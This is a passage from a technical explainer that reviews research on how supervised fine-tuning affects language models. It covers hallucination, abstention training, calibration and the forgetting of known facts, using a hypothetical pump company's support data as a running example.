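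The TriviaQA test comes closer to what the pump company needs. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. They trained a second model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. They trained a third model on just as many "I don't know" answers, but assigned them to questions at random. That model did not become more likely to say "I don't know" as the test questions became less familiar.

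Only the second model learned when to refuse. If the pump company scattered 500 refusals at random through its training data, it should expect its model to behave like the third, refusing some questions it could answer and inventing torque values for pumps it has never encountered. To put the refusals on the right questions, the company has to know what the base model knows, which is the main difficulty with abstention training.

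Goldberg concluded that developers must use reinforcement learning for questions of knowledge, because a made-up answer usually earns a bad score. Kang and colleagues' next experiments show that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how responses are scored. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3, while abstaining earned −3 in one version and 0 in the other.

A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong answer −3, so a random guess among four letters averaged −1.75. That is better than abstaining when abstaining scores −3, but worse when it scores 0. In the first case, the models guessed more often as questions became less familiar. In the second, they abstained more often, and answering had a positive expected score only if the model had more than a 60% chance of being right. The models had first gone through SFT so that they already abstained some of the time, because reinforcement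 learning can't reward "I don't know" if a model never writes it.

The same fallback affects reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning when no one can check them all. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. When every unfamiliar answer in the training set was correct, the reward model gave unfamiliar answers high scores whether or not they were true, and when every one was wrong, it gave them low scores. The first kind of reward model would encourage the pump model to invent torques.

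They used this result to improve biographies and plot summaries. One reward model learned from answers by GPT-3.5, which knew things that Llama 2 7B did not. Another, which they call conservative, learned from Llama's own answers, which were mostly wrong wherever the subject was unfamiliar. In the 2024 version of the paper, Kang and colleagues report the average share of true facts in the results:

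| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with conservative rewards called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth. Across the test set, that model gave at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones.

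These experiments are good evidence that models fall back on a blind guess, at least when a question is entirely unfamiliar. Some of the results also held for a second model, Mistral 7B. But both models are small and old by current standards, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't cover partly familiar questions well. Most of the pump company's questions are partly familiar, because the model knows a lot about centrifugal pumps in general but nothing about the P-55.

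### Why tone transfers more easily than facts

All 10,000 of the company's replies may share the same brisk technical tone, while the P-40 torque may appear in only three. Learning the tone from one reply lowers the model's loss on the next, but learning the P-40's bolt torque doesn't help it predict the P-55's. The base model can already write confident technical prose, so SFT only has to make that style more likely, whereas it has to store the torque as a new fact.

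In a long answer, the blind guess therefore includes whatever the unfamiliar targets have in common, such as their length, layout and number of details. If the staff usually give a torque, a part number and a service interval, the model will tend to supply all three for a pump it knows nothing about, and each can be wrong.

In an illustration from Kang and colleagues, a model trained on detailed biographies wrote that Edith Wilson was the wife of Lyndon Johnson and first lady from 1958 to 1962. She was actually married to Woodrow Wilson. A model trained on shorter biographies, which left out details unfamiliar to the model, wrote only that she was a former first lady. Training on shorter biographies gave the model fewer details to guess, but its answer also told the user less.

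Assertive wording transfers in the same way, which may explain why Abu Ahmad and colleagues found it in some scientific models that had become less confident internally. Hedging can also transfer if the training targets contain it. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024), Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur measured how confident a model was in its predictions and added matching expressions of uncertainty to the targets. After SFT, the model's hedges were well calibrated, particularly in answers that made a single claim.

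*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a similar method. It takes the model's own answers, adds hedges that match the model's confidence in each claim, and trains on the result with the ordinary SFT loss. This is meant to change how the model words its claims without changing which claims it makes. Both methods use the same kind of training that removes hedges when the target answers have none, so the pump model's lack of hedging comes from the staff's replies, which were appropriate for people who had the drawings.

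### Training on a larger model's answers

Many developers have a larger model write the target answers, because this is much cheaper than paying experts. This creates the problem described in the imitation argument, because the larger model knows more than the student. Schulman and Goldberg both raised this in 2023, when developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's output. Schulman predicted that the small models would hallucinate more. Goldberg added that they might learn to abstain on questions that they could answer but ChatGPT could not.

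*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT had copied its manner much better than its accuracy. As the amount of imitation data grew, their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's in length, word choice, authoritative tone and use of lists. Human raters liked the answers, but automatic tests showed weak factuality. A company that judged its fine-tuned model by reading a few dozen answers could easily mistake this manner for accuracy.

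Wee and Baghdadi (2024) test this more directly in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*. They put TriviaQA questions to the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of the original LLaMA. For each version, they built a training set that paired each question with the correct answer if that version had got it right and "I don't know" if it hadn't. They then fine-tuned the 7B model on each set and tested it on 17,524 new questions after each of five passes through the data.

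With the 13B model's labels, wrong answers rose by 125% on average over the five tests. Correct answers rose by 11%, and "I don't know" fell by 16%. The percentages make the trade look worse than the counts do, because there were few wrong answers to begin with:

| Mean over five tests | Labels from the 7B model | Labels from the 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 704 | 1,491 |
| Correct | 7,043 | 7,830 |
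| "I don't know" | 9,777 | 8,202 |

The model trained on the 13B labels answered about 1,575 more questions, and half of those extra answers were wrong. The share of its answers that were wrong rose from 9% to 16%. Some users might accept that trade for trivia, but the company would not accept it for bolt torques.

The experiment supports the imitation argument but doesn't rule out another explanation. The 13B model got more questions right, so the training set based on its results contained fewer "I don't know" targets, and that alone could make the student answer more often. A better comparison would keep the number of refusals equal and change only which questions they were attached to, as Kang and colleagues did. The targets were also plain answers or refusals, not free text from the larger model, so the experiment didn't test the effect of imitating its tone. If anything, an ordinary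 set of teacher-written answers would be riskier, because it would probably contain far fewer refusals.

### Confidence before and after fine-tuning

In the pressure example, SFT removed the hedges but left the probabilities calibrated. If real models behaved that way, the company could read the 10% from the model's output probabilities and send the question to a person.

Some theory supports this hope. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* argues that training with the SFT loss should produce calibrated answers if the questions resemble the training data and the model can tell, before it starts writing, how its possible answers are distributed. The second condition often fails when the model reasons step by step to an answer.

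The first condition is a problem for the pump company even if the topic doesn't change. After several passes through the data, the model may have memorised the limits of all 1,000 pumps and put nearly all its probability on one value for each. Nothing in the training data then teaches it to be less certain about pump 1,001.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) reports the best result in favour of SFT. It uses expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. SFT reduced this error from 0.163 to 0.034 for Qwen3-4B, averaged over seven tasks. Reinforcement learning and training on preferred and rejected answers both made confidence less reliable.

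Unlike in ordinary domain tuning, the researchers trained the model on its own correct answers for the maths and trivia tasks, so the answers reflected knowledge it already had. They also trained it to judge whether its answers were right. When they instead used the solutions supplied with a maths dataset, the model's accuracy on that dataset fell from 92.5% to 83.09%. Training on its own correct solutions raised accuracy to 94.62%.

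Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, tested the more common arrangement, in which a larger model writes the targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a 32B model's correct solutions to maths problems. They measured how well the 7B model's confidence before answering separated problems it would solve from those it wouldn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average over four test sets was 0.594 for the original model and 0.526 after SFT. When the 7B model wrote its own solutions and the larger model corrected its token probabilities, the score was 0.644.

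That fits the imitation argument, since a larger model's solutions show the student how to proceed on problems that are easy only for the larger model. But the evidence is weak. On the largest of the four test sets, SFT lowered the score only from 0.613 to 0.580. Reinforcement learning, which uses no teacher's solutions, lowered the average to 0.320, so imitation is not the only way to lose this ability. The SFT model's confidence was also the most useful of the three for abandoning bad solutions partway through.

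Ordinary SFT can make a model's confidence scores better or worse at ranking its outputs by quality, and it is hard to predict which. *Confident in a Confidence Score* compared models before and after SFT in 216 combinations of model, task and confidence score. The scores became worse at ranking in 112 cases and better in 104, and 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements were statistically significant. Scores based on token probabilities tended to become overconfident, while scores based on agreement between repeated samples tended to become underconfident. In one case, a model gave a correct answer about lightning with a score of 0.39 before SFT, and a wrong one with a score of 0.70 afterwards.

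A threshold set on the base model may therefore fail on the fine-tuned one. If the pump company had sent every answer below 0.5 to a person for review, the correct answer about lightning would have been reviewed and the wrong one would have gone out unchecked.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed one model through its whole training. Tülu 3 8B is useful for this because its developers published a checkpoint after each stage. They asked each checkpoint 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%:

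| Checkpoint | Confident wrong answers | Share of all confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 63 | 4% |
| After SFT | 258 | 8% |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 852 | 13% |

SFT quadrupled the number of confident errors, partly because it made the model confident more often; the number of confident correct answers also doubled. Later stages added more errors than SFT did. The exact multiples are uncertain, since different tables in the paper give 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the same pretrained model. The confidence score is an average per token. A three-token answer with 95% on each token has a probability of 86% as a whole, so an error rate of 8% doesn't by itself prove that the model is overconfident.

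Average token probability works even less well as a measure of confidence when the model answers in full sentences. In a second series of checkpoints, based on Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT. The fine-tuned model had started answering in sentences, and ordinary uncertainty about phrasing pulled the average below the 95% cut-off. With the cut-off at 80%, confident errors rose slightly, from 1,341 to 1,473. The pump model also answers in sentences, so the company would do better to check the probability the model assigns to the torque value itself.

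Checking whether the model repeats its answer may not catch these errors either. Huang, Li and colleagues sampled ten new answers to questions that fully trained chat models had got confidently wrong. For 68.4% of the errors, the model repeated the same false name. A detection method based on disagreement between samples scored 0.51 on the chat models, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.78 on pretrained models.

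Studies that compare only the first and last checkpoints can't separate the effects of SFT from those of later stages. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models before SFT and after the final stage. Accuracy on MMLU rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but expected calibration error rose by 13.1 points. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) likewise found that confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy in three other comparisons of model families on reasoning tasks. A chat model has therefore probably lost some calibration before an organisation fine-tunes it.

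Another problem with asking the model how sure it is comes from where the answer appears in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for it. To have the model check a torque, the pump company should paste the answer into a new user message and ask whether it is correct.

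## How learning new facts damages old ones

The fine-tuned pump model gets the unit of dynamic viscosity wrong, although the base model got it right and none of the 10,000 training replies contradicts the correct answer. Experiments since 2024 suggest that such errors come from the new facts in the training data. As the model memorises unfamiliar torques and seal kits, it loses some of the facts it learned earlier.

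Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment, reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They took PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained, and fine-tuned it on 6,142 short questions and answers from Wikidata, a public database of facts. There were 12 types of question, such as "Where was X born?" and "What is the capital of X?" Each training set had a different share of questions whose answers the model didn't already know.

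No name appeared in both the training set and the test set, so fine-tuning couldn't supply the answer to a test question. If one fine-tuned model scored lower than another, it was making worse use of facts learned before fine-tuning.

### Sorting facts by what the model knows

To label the questions, Gekhman and colleagues developed SLiCK, which sorts facts by how reliably a particular model produces them. For each question, they built ten prompts, each with a different set of four worked examples. With each prompt they took one greedy answer, for which the model always picks the most probable token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. That gives 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question, and the category depends on how many are right:

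| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All right | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some right | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | None right | At least one right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
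| Unknown | None right | None right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The "unknown" label was reliable, since fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly. Exact match was also a fair test here. Of 100 answers from the pretrained model that were marked wrong by exact match, 90 were actually wrong.

The method needs 170 answers to label one question, so labelling 10,000 questions would take 1.7 million answers. The pump company would first have to turn its replies into short questions, since one reply may contain several facts.

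### Damage that comes late in training

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When half the training questions were unknown, accuracy on new questions peaked when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. Across the training sets, the peak came after 5 to 10 epochs, or passes through the data. After 50 epochs, the model had memorised the whole training set and its accuracy on new questions had fallen.

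A training set with more unknown questions also has fewer known ones, which could lower accuracy by itself. Gekhman and colleagues checked this by deleting the unknown questions and training on the rest. The deletion made almost no difference at peak accuracy, before the models trained on the full set had learned the unknown examples. After 50 epochs, when they had learned them, the models trained without unknown questions were clearly more accurate, and their advantage grew with the share of questions deleted.

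Early stopping, which means ending training when accuracy on a separate validation set peaks, therefore avoided most of the damage. But at that point the model has learned few of the new facts. If the pump company is fine-tuning to teach the model torques, early stopping protects the model's knowledge of the viscosity unit, but the model doesn't learn most of the torques.

The choice of validation questions also affects when training stops. Gekhman and colleagues used questions about facts that were absent from the training data. If the company used rephrased questions about the P-40 instead, accuracy would keep rising as the model memorised the replies, and training would continue after the model's answers about older facts start to get worse. Choosing when to stop is also harder when the data mixes many tasks, because each task may have a different best stopping point.

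Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear regression over all their training sets and epochs:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

|D| is the number of training examples, and the two N terms count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy.

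Take a training set that is half known and half unknown. Suppose that at early stopping the model has learned 90% of the known examples and 10% of the unknown ones, which are 45% and 5% of the whole set. The formula gives

$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.45 - 8.3 \times 0.05 = 39.8$$

Once the model has learned everything, it gives

$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5 - 8.3 \times 0.5 = 36.4$$

The formula predicts a loss of 3.4 points. Measured accuracy for this training set fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, a loss of 4.2 points. The formula therefore gets the size of the loss from learning unknown facts about right, but both accuracies it predicts are too low. Even for a model that had learned every known example and no unknown ones, it would predict only 40.6%.

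The four-point loss understates the damage, because about a third of the test questions were unknown to the model from the start, and it got nearly all of those wrong whatever the training. The damage is much clearer on highly known facts. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of questions about highly known facts correctly at early stopping, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs.

### Less certain facts made the best training data

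Gekhman and colleagues also trained one model on each SLiCK category, and one on the natural mixture of all four. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent at early stopping, then after 50 epochs:

| Training examples | All test questions | Highly known questions | Maybe-known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
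| Weakly known | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

Training on the facts a model knows best did little harm, but training on maybe-known facts gave better results overall. It raised accuracy on other maybe-known questions by almost ten points compared with training on highly known facts, with almost no loss of accuracy on highly known questions. This is probably because it trains the model to produce answers that it has stored but doesn't always give.

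The natural mixture did about as well as the maybe-known set at early stopping, but fell behind it with longer training. Training on weakly known facts had an effect more like training on unknown ones, reducing accuracy on highly known questions to 73.5% by the end. A company that kept only the replies its base model could already produce every time would discard useful examples along with harmful ones.

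All these results come from one model and very short answers. Gekhman and colleagues note that long answers would need a different way of deciding which facts the model has already learned.

### The same loss in other models

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. They tested the model on other highly known facts. Accuracy reached 93% within one or two epochs, as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them.

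A model trained on the known facts alone ended at 95.8%. Both models learned the same answer format, so a change in phrasing can't explain the gap between them, although it did explain most of the apparent losses in the medical experiment by Chen and colleagues.

Two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, ended 11 to 12 points below the versions trained only on known facts. Losses were greater on maybe-known facts, at 18 to 19 points in the larger models and about 21 in the small one. A test set of only facts the base model never misses would therefore understate the damage.

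Training the small model only on highly known facts also lowered its accuracy on weakly known ones, from roughly 16% to 4 or 5%. This was lower than after training on the mixture with unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on highly known facts makes weakly known ones harder to retrieve, but they didn't test this.

The losses may be smaller with ordinary instruction data. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, accuracy on known facts rose from 82.1% to 86.9% and then fell to 79.5%, a net loss of about six questions on a 229-question test. The pump company's data is probably more like the data in the controlled experiment, since most of its replies depend on facts the base model doesn't have.

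### Testing three explanations

Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible causes of this damage. The first is imitation, where the model learns a habit of answering without grounds and extends it to questions it could have answered. The second is limited capacity, where the model has room for only so many facts and new ones displace old ones. The third is interference, where new facts alter the parts of the model that similar old facts depend on.

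To separate these, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had city-like names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country the place was in, so the two kinds of training data differed only in the names.

The model learned every new fact in both cases. With a million city-like names, its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, the loss stayed between 0 and 4 points, whether the model learned a thousand facts or a million.

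Only interference predicts that the form of the name will matter this much. If the model were running out of capacity, a million identifiers should have done similar damage to a million city-like names. If it were learning a general habit of answering without grounds, that habit should also have developed in both cases, since both taught the model the same number of unknown facts.

Comparing two extremes doesn't show whether damage rises steadily with resemblance. Kaplan and colleagues therefore made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each city-like name with pieces of identifiers. They compared the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent each name inside the model before fine-tuning, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

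| Kind of name | Mean cosine similarity to real cities | Points lost after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The more closely the new names resembled real cities, the more the model forgot. The answers mattered very little. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries with invented ones or random labels, the model still lost 38 to 41 points after training on a million city-like names and about 4 after training on a million identifiers.

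Under both kinds of training, the vectors for real places moved by about 5% as the model learned the question format. They moved no further when the new names were identifiers, but the movement reached 11% when the names were city-like. One would expect this if learning about Bergadena disturbs what the model has stored about Milan.

### How similar names overlap in memory

Kaplan and colleagues explain the result with an associative memory, a simple mathematical model of a store that retrieves an answer when given a subject. Each subject x has a key, the vector k_x that represents it inside the network. Each possible answer y has an output direction u_y. The store W is the sum of all the pairings of a key with the direction of its correct answer f(x):

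$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}$$

To answer a question about x, the model gives each candidate a score and picks the highest:

$$s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

When asked which country Milan is in, the model initially gives Italy a higher score than Greece. The margin is the difference between the correct answer's score and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. The model forgets the fact when a wrong answer scores higher than the correct one.

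Now train the model on "Bergadena is in Greece". One training step with learning rate η adds a new pairing to the same store:

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u})\,k_{\text{Bergadena}}^{\top}$$

Here ū is the average output direction under the model's current probabilities. The step raises the score of Greece for Bergadena, as intended. But the store is shared, so it also changes the scores for Milan:

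$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle \times \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\,k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

The part before the multiplication sign is the size of the push towards Greece. The last part is the overlap between the two keys, which determines how much of the push reaches Milan. For keys of length 1, the overlap equals their cosine similarity. If the overlap is zero, training on Bergadena doesn't affect Milan, however large the push is.

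Suppose a model scores Italy 2 points above Greece as the country for Milan, and learning one new Greek place raises Greece's score by 1 point relative to Italy's for that place. If each new place has an overlap of 0.7 with Milan, learning it also raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.7 points relative to Italy's. After three such places, Greece has gained 2.1 points and the model answers "Greece" for Milan. With an overlap of 0.1, this would take more than 20 new Greek places.

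In the experiments, the new places belonged to many countries, so the pushes partly cancelled. What grows with the number of facts is mostly the random variation left over. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting an old fact h as

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\rho_{jh}^2$$

Here M is the number of new facts, ρ_jh is the overlap between new subject j and old subject h, m_h is the old fact's margin, and d is the length of the vectors. The function g falls as the quantity in brackets rises. Forgetting is therefore more likely with more new facts, greater overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely with a larger margin or longer vectors. The margin's effect is consistent with the greater losses on maybe-known facts, which presumably started with smaller margins.

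The formula predicts forgetting less accurately when both the number and the type of names change. With the cosine of 0.45 from the table, a million identifiers give an S_h of at least 200,000. Ten thousand city-like names can give at most 10,000, because a squared cosine can't exceed 1. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the city-like names. Either cosine similarity is a poor measure of the overlap that matters, or the formula leaves something out.

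It also assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, although the measured vectors moved, and that every new fact has a different answer, although the experiments reused country names. Kaplan and colleagues offer it as a way to rank cases by risk, not to predict exact losses. It is most convincing when used to compare different kinds of names at the same number of facts.

The formula also implies that longer vectors leave more room to keep keys apart, so a small model may suffer more interference. The million identifiers rule out a simple limit on the number of facts, but not every effect of size.

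### What this means for domain names

Names within a field tend to be similar. The pump company sells a P-40, a P-55 and probably several variants of each. Drugs of the same class often share an ending, such as "-pril" for one group of blood-pressure drugs, and court cases take their names from parties with common surnames. If the results of the experiments with places also apply to these names, learning facts about them should do more damage to old facts than learning the same number of facts about unrelated codes.

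Facts the base model already has about similar names would be most at risk. For the pump company, these might be public specifications of its older pumps or of competitors' pumps with similar model numbers. For a hospital, training on a new drug could damage what the model had learned about the doses or interactions of older drugs whose names have the same ending. Kaplan and colleagues tested only places and countries, so this is an inference.

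Renaming the products with random identifiers wouldn't help, because customers ask about the P-40 by name. But before training, the company could compare the base model's vectors for its product names with those for names the model already knows. It could then test the known facts about the closest matches before and after fine-tuning.

The wording of the question can carry damage too. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B facts about 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on reasoning questions about 1,000 others it had never met. They measured how much accuracy on known people fell, compared with fine-tuning on known people only:

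| Test question, compared with the training questions | Share of words in common | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | 1.00 | 25.57% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.80% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.61% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.65% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 0.52 | 5.90% |

Changing the wording reduced the damage far more than changing the meaning did. For the pump company, training on thousands of replies to "What is the torque for the casing bolts on the …?" might therefore make the model worse at similarly worded questions about standard bolts, which it could answer before fine-tuning.

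Shared wording can't be enough to cause the damage, though. Kaplan and colleagues asked about identifiers and real cities in the same words, yet the identifiers did little damage. One possible reason is that Kaplan's training data also included known facts of the same kind. Dang and colleagues found that including such facts made a large difference. They replaced some of the training examples for one attribute, such as a person's university, with examples about unknown people. Damage rose slowly at first if the remaining known examples stayed in the data, but if they removed those, even a few unknown examples did severe damage.

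A low overall share of unknown facts therefore does not guarantee that fine-tuning is safe. The company's data might be mostly familiar engineering but still contain one type of fact, such as casing-bolt torques, that the base model almost never recalls correctly.

### How one new fact spreads

The experiments so far taught models thousands of facts at once. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of a single text. With the help of a language model, they wrote 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords, such as a colour, a food or a job. They inserted one text at a time into otherwise ordinary training and checked whether its keyword began to appear in unrelated answers.

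One text about hurricanes ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also brought up vermilion when describing sand and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming, and measure it as

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over test prompts of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{prompt})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

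The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was in its text before training. Priming usually followed if the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand, and there was very little priming above that level. The pattern held for three families of models. Three presentations of a text, spaced 20 training steps apart, were enough to produce it. When Sun and colleagues rewrote texts to make the keyword less surprising, priming fell, which suggests that surprise is a cause.

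If a torque in the pump data is one of fifty values to which the model assigns equal probability, its probability is 2%, well above the threshold. An arbitrary seal-kit number would be much less probable, so it might be more likely to appear in answers about other pumps. Li and Liu found stock currency amounts in unrelated financial summaries, which looks like a similar problem, although those amounts came from many examples rather than one.

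Priming was mostly confined to the same theme. After training on the hurricane text, "vermilion" spread much less into answers about countries or jobs than into answers about colours. Putting the text in the prompt instead of training on it caused much less priming.

These results are compatible with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the type of answer hardly matters, because the two studies measured different things. Kaplan and colleagues counted only answers that became wrong, while Sun and colleagues measured how much a keyword's probability changed. A keyword whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a priming ratio of 100, but it will almost never replace the right answer. Sun and colleagues could not explain how priming works. It rose together with memorisation of the inserted text in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

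### When the damage begins

Early stopping works only if the model learns the new material before it loses old facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model, with 44 million weights, on biographies of 64,000 invented people and then fine-tuned it on new people only. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Adding the original people to the fine-tuning data limited how much performance the model had lost by the end, but didn't prevent the early drop.

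In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, even the model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of highly known questions correctly at early stopping. The difference may come from the models, since PaLM 2-S was far larger and its training data probably included its best-known facts in many different texts. The pump company can't assume either pattern will hold for its model, so it should test the model on old facts from the first few hundred steps onward.

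The small model also shows how a network first acquires facts. Early in pretraining, it learned how common each birthplace, employer and other detail was across all the people. Its performance then plateaued for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It learned which details belonged to whom only after this plateau.

On the plateau, the model spread its probability over the possible values, like the model in the pressure example. Once it began to learn about individuals, it became overconfident about people who weren't in its training data, and its loss on them rose above what it would have been if the model had relied on the overall frequencies. It was still less confident about them than about people in its training data, so its probabilities still gave some indication that an answer was fabricated.

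In a separate run, further training on people who had appeared only rarely in the model's earlier training data raised accuracy on those people from about 50% to nearly 70%, without the rapid collapse. This resembles Gekhman and colleagues' good results with maybe-known facts. In both cases, training strengthened facts that the model had already partly learned.

The studies disagree about which part of the network is damaged. These models alternate between attention layers, which combine information from different words, and feed-forward layers, which seem to store many of the facts. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed stable while old facts disappeared, and they reproduced the main results in a tiny feed-forward network with no attention. Kaplan and colleagues likewise found almost the same forgetting when they updated only the feed-forward layers.

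Dang and colleagues found that accuracy and attention to the person's name both fell as the share of unknown facts rose. Adding a penalty to keep the output of the attention layers steady reduced forgetting. But on real-world questions, accuracy improved under this penalty even though attention to the names fell further. Weaker attention to names therefore can't be the whole cause of the forgetting, and the evidence for damage to stored facts in the feed-forward layers is stronger.

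A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model may still hold a fact but fail to produce it, and they count this the same as not holding it. Kaplan and colleagues also allow that the fact may remain. If the pump model still has the pascal-second in its weights, a different prompt might elicit it.

### Weighing interference against imitation

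Kaplan and colleagues conclude that hallucination after SFT comes mainly from interference rather than a learned habit of guessing. Their evidence is good for forgetting, the only error they scored. The results don't show what the model would output when asked about a town it had not learned, or how often it would invent a country.

The version of the imitation explanation they tested is also broad, in which training on any unknown fact makes the model worse at questions in general. Kang and colleagues make the narrower prediction that a model falls back on a blind guess as questions become unfamiliar. Milan is familiar, so on their account training on random identifiers should have little effect on the model's answers about it. The small losses from training on identifiers count against the broad version but are compatible with the narrow one.

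A modified version of the broad account might also hold. The model could learn to guess a country for anything that looks like "Loc_fcfb46ee" without doing so for real cities. If this guessing spread to similar names, it could also produce the steady rise from 2.1 to 10.3 points. Interference still explains forgetting better, because it also accounts for why the real cities' vectors moved.

Gekhman and colleagues tested their models on seven types of question that were absent from the training data, and learning unknown facts did harm there too. For example, learning where one place is located could lead to a wrong answer about who founded something else. They took this as evidence for imitation, meaning that the model had learned to answer without grounds. The harm was smaller than on the question types in the training data, with a regression coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3. Interference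 could also explain these results, since places, companies and founders often share parts of their names.

An experiment could separate the accounts more directly. Researchers would start with a model that outputs "I don't know" when asked which country an obscure town is in, then train one copy on city-like names and another on identifiers. If a general habit of answering causes fabrication, both copies should start giving false countries. If fabrication depends on overlap, the copy trained on identifiers should still output "I don't know" much more often than the other copy.

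The two mechanisms may also work together. Imitation explains why the pump model outputs a torque for the P-55 instead of a request for the drawing, and overlap may influence which torque it outputs. The associative memory has no stored answer for the P-55, so even a small influence from the P-40's 35 Nm could determine the result. Kang and colleagues' blind guess doesn't depend on the question, but this kind of guess would tend towards the values of similarly named pumps. The company could check its model's wrong answers for that pattern.

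Interference is currently the best-supported explanation for why the model gave the wrong unit of viscosity, and imitation for why it confidently stated a torque for a pump it never learned about. Kaplan and colleagues tested their remedies, which limit how much training changes the model, only for their effect on forgetting.

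## Limiting the training answers to what the model knows

If unfamiliar facts in the target answers cause both fabrication and forgetting, the company could remove them before training. Gekhman and colleagues simply deleted whole questions, which protected the model's existing knowledge during long training. A support reply is harder to clean than a quiz question because it mixes facts that are familiar to the base model with unfamiliar ones.

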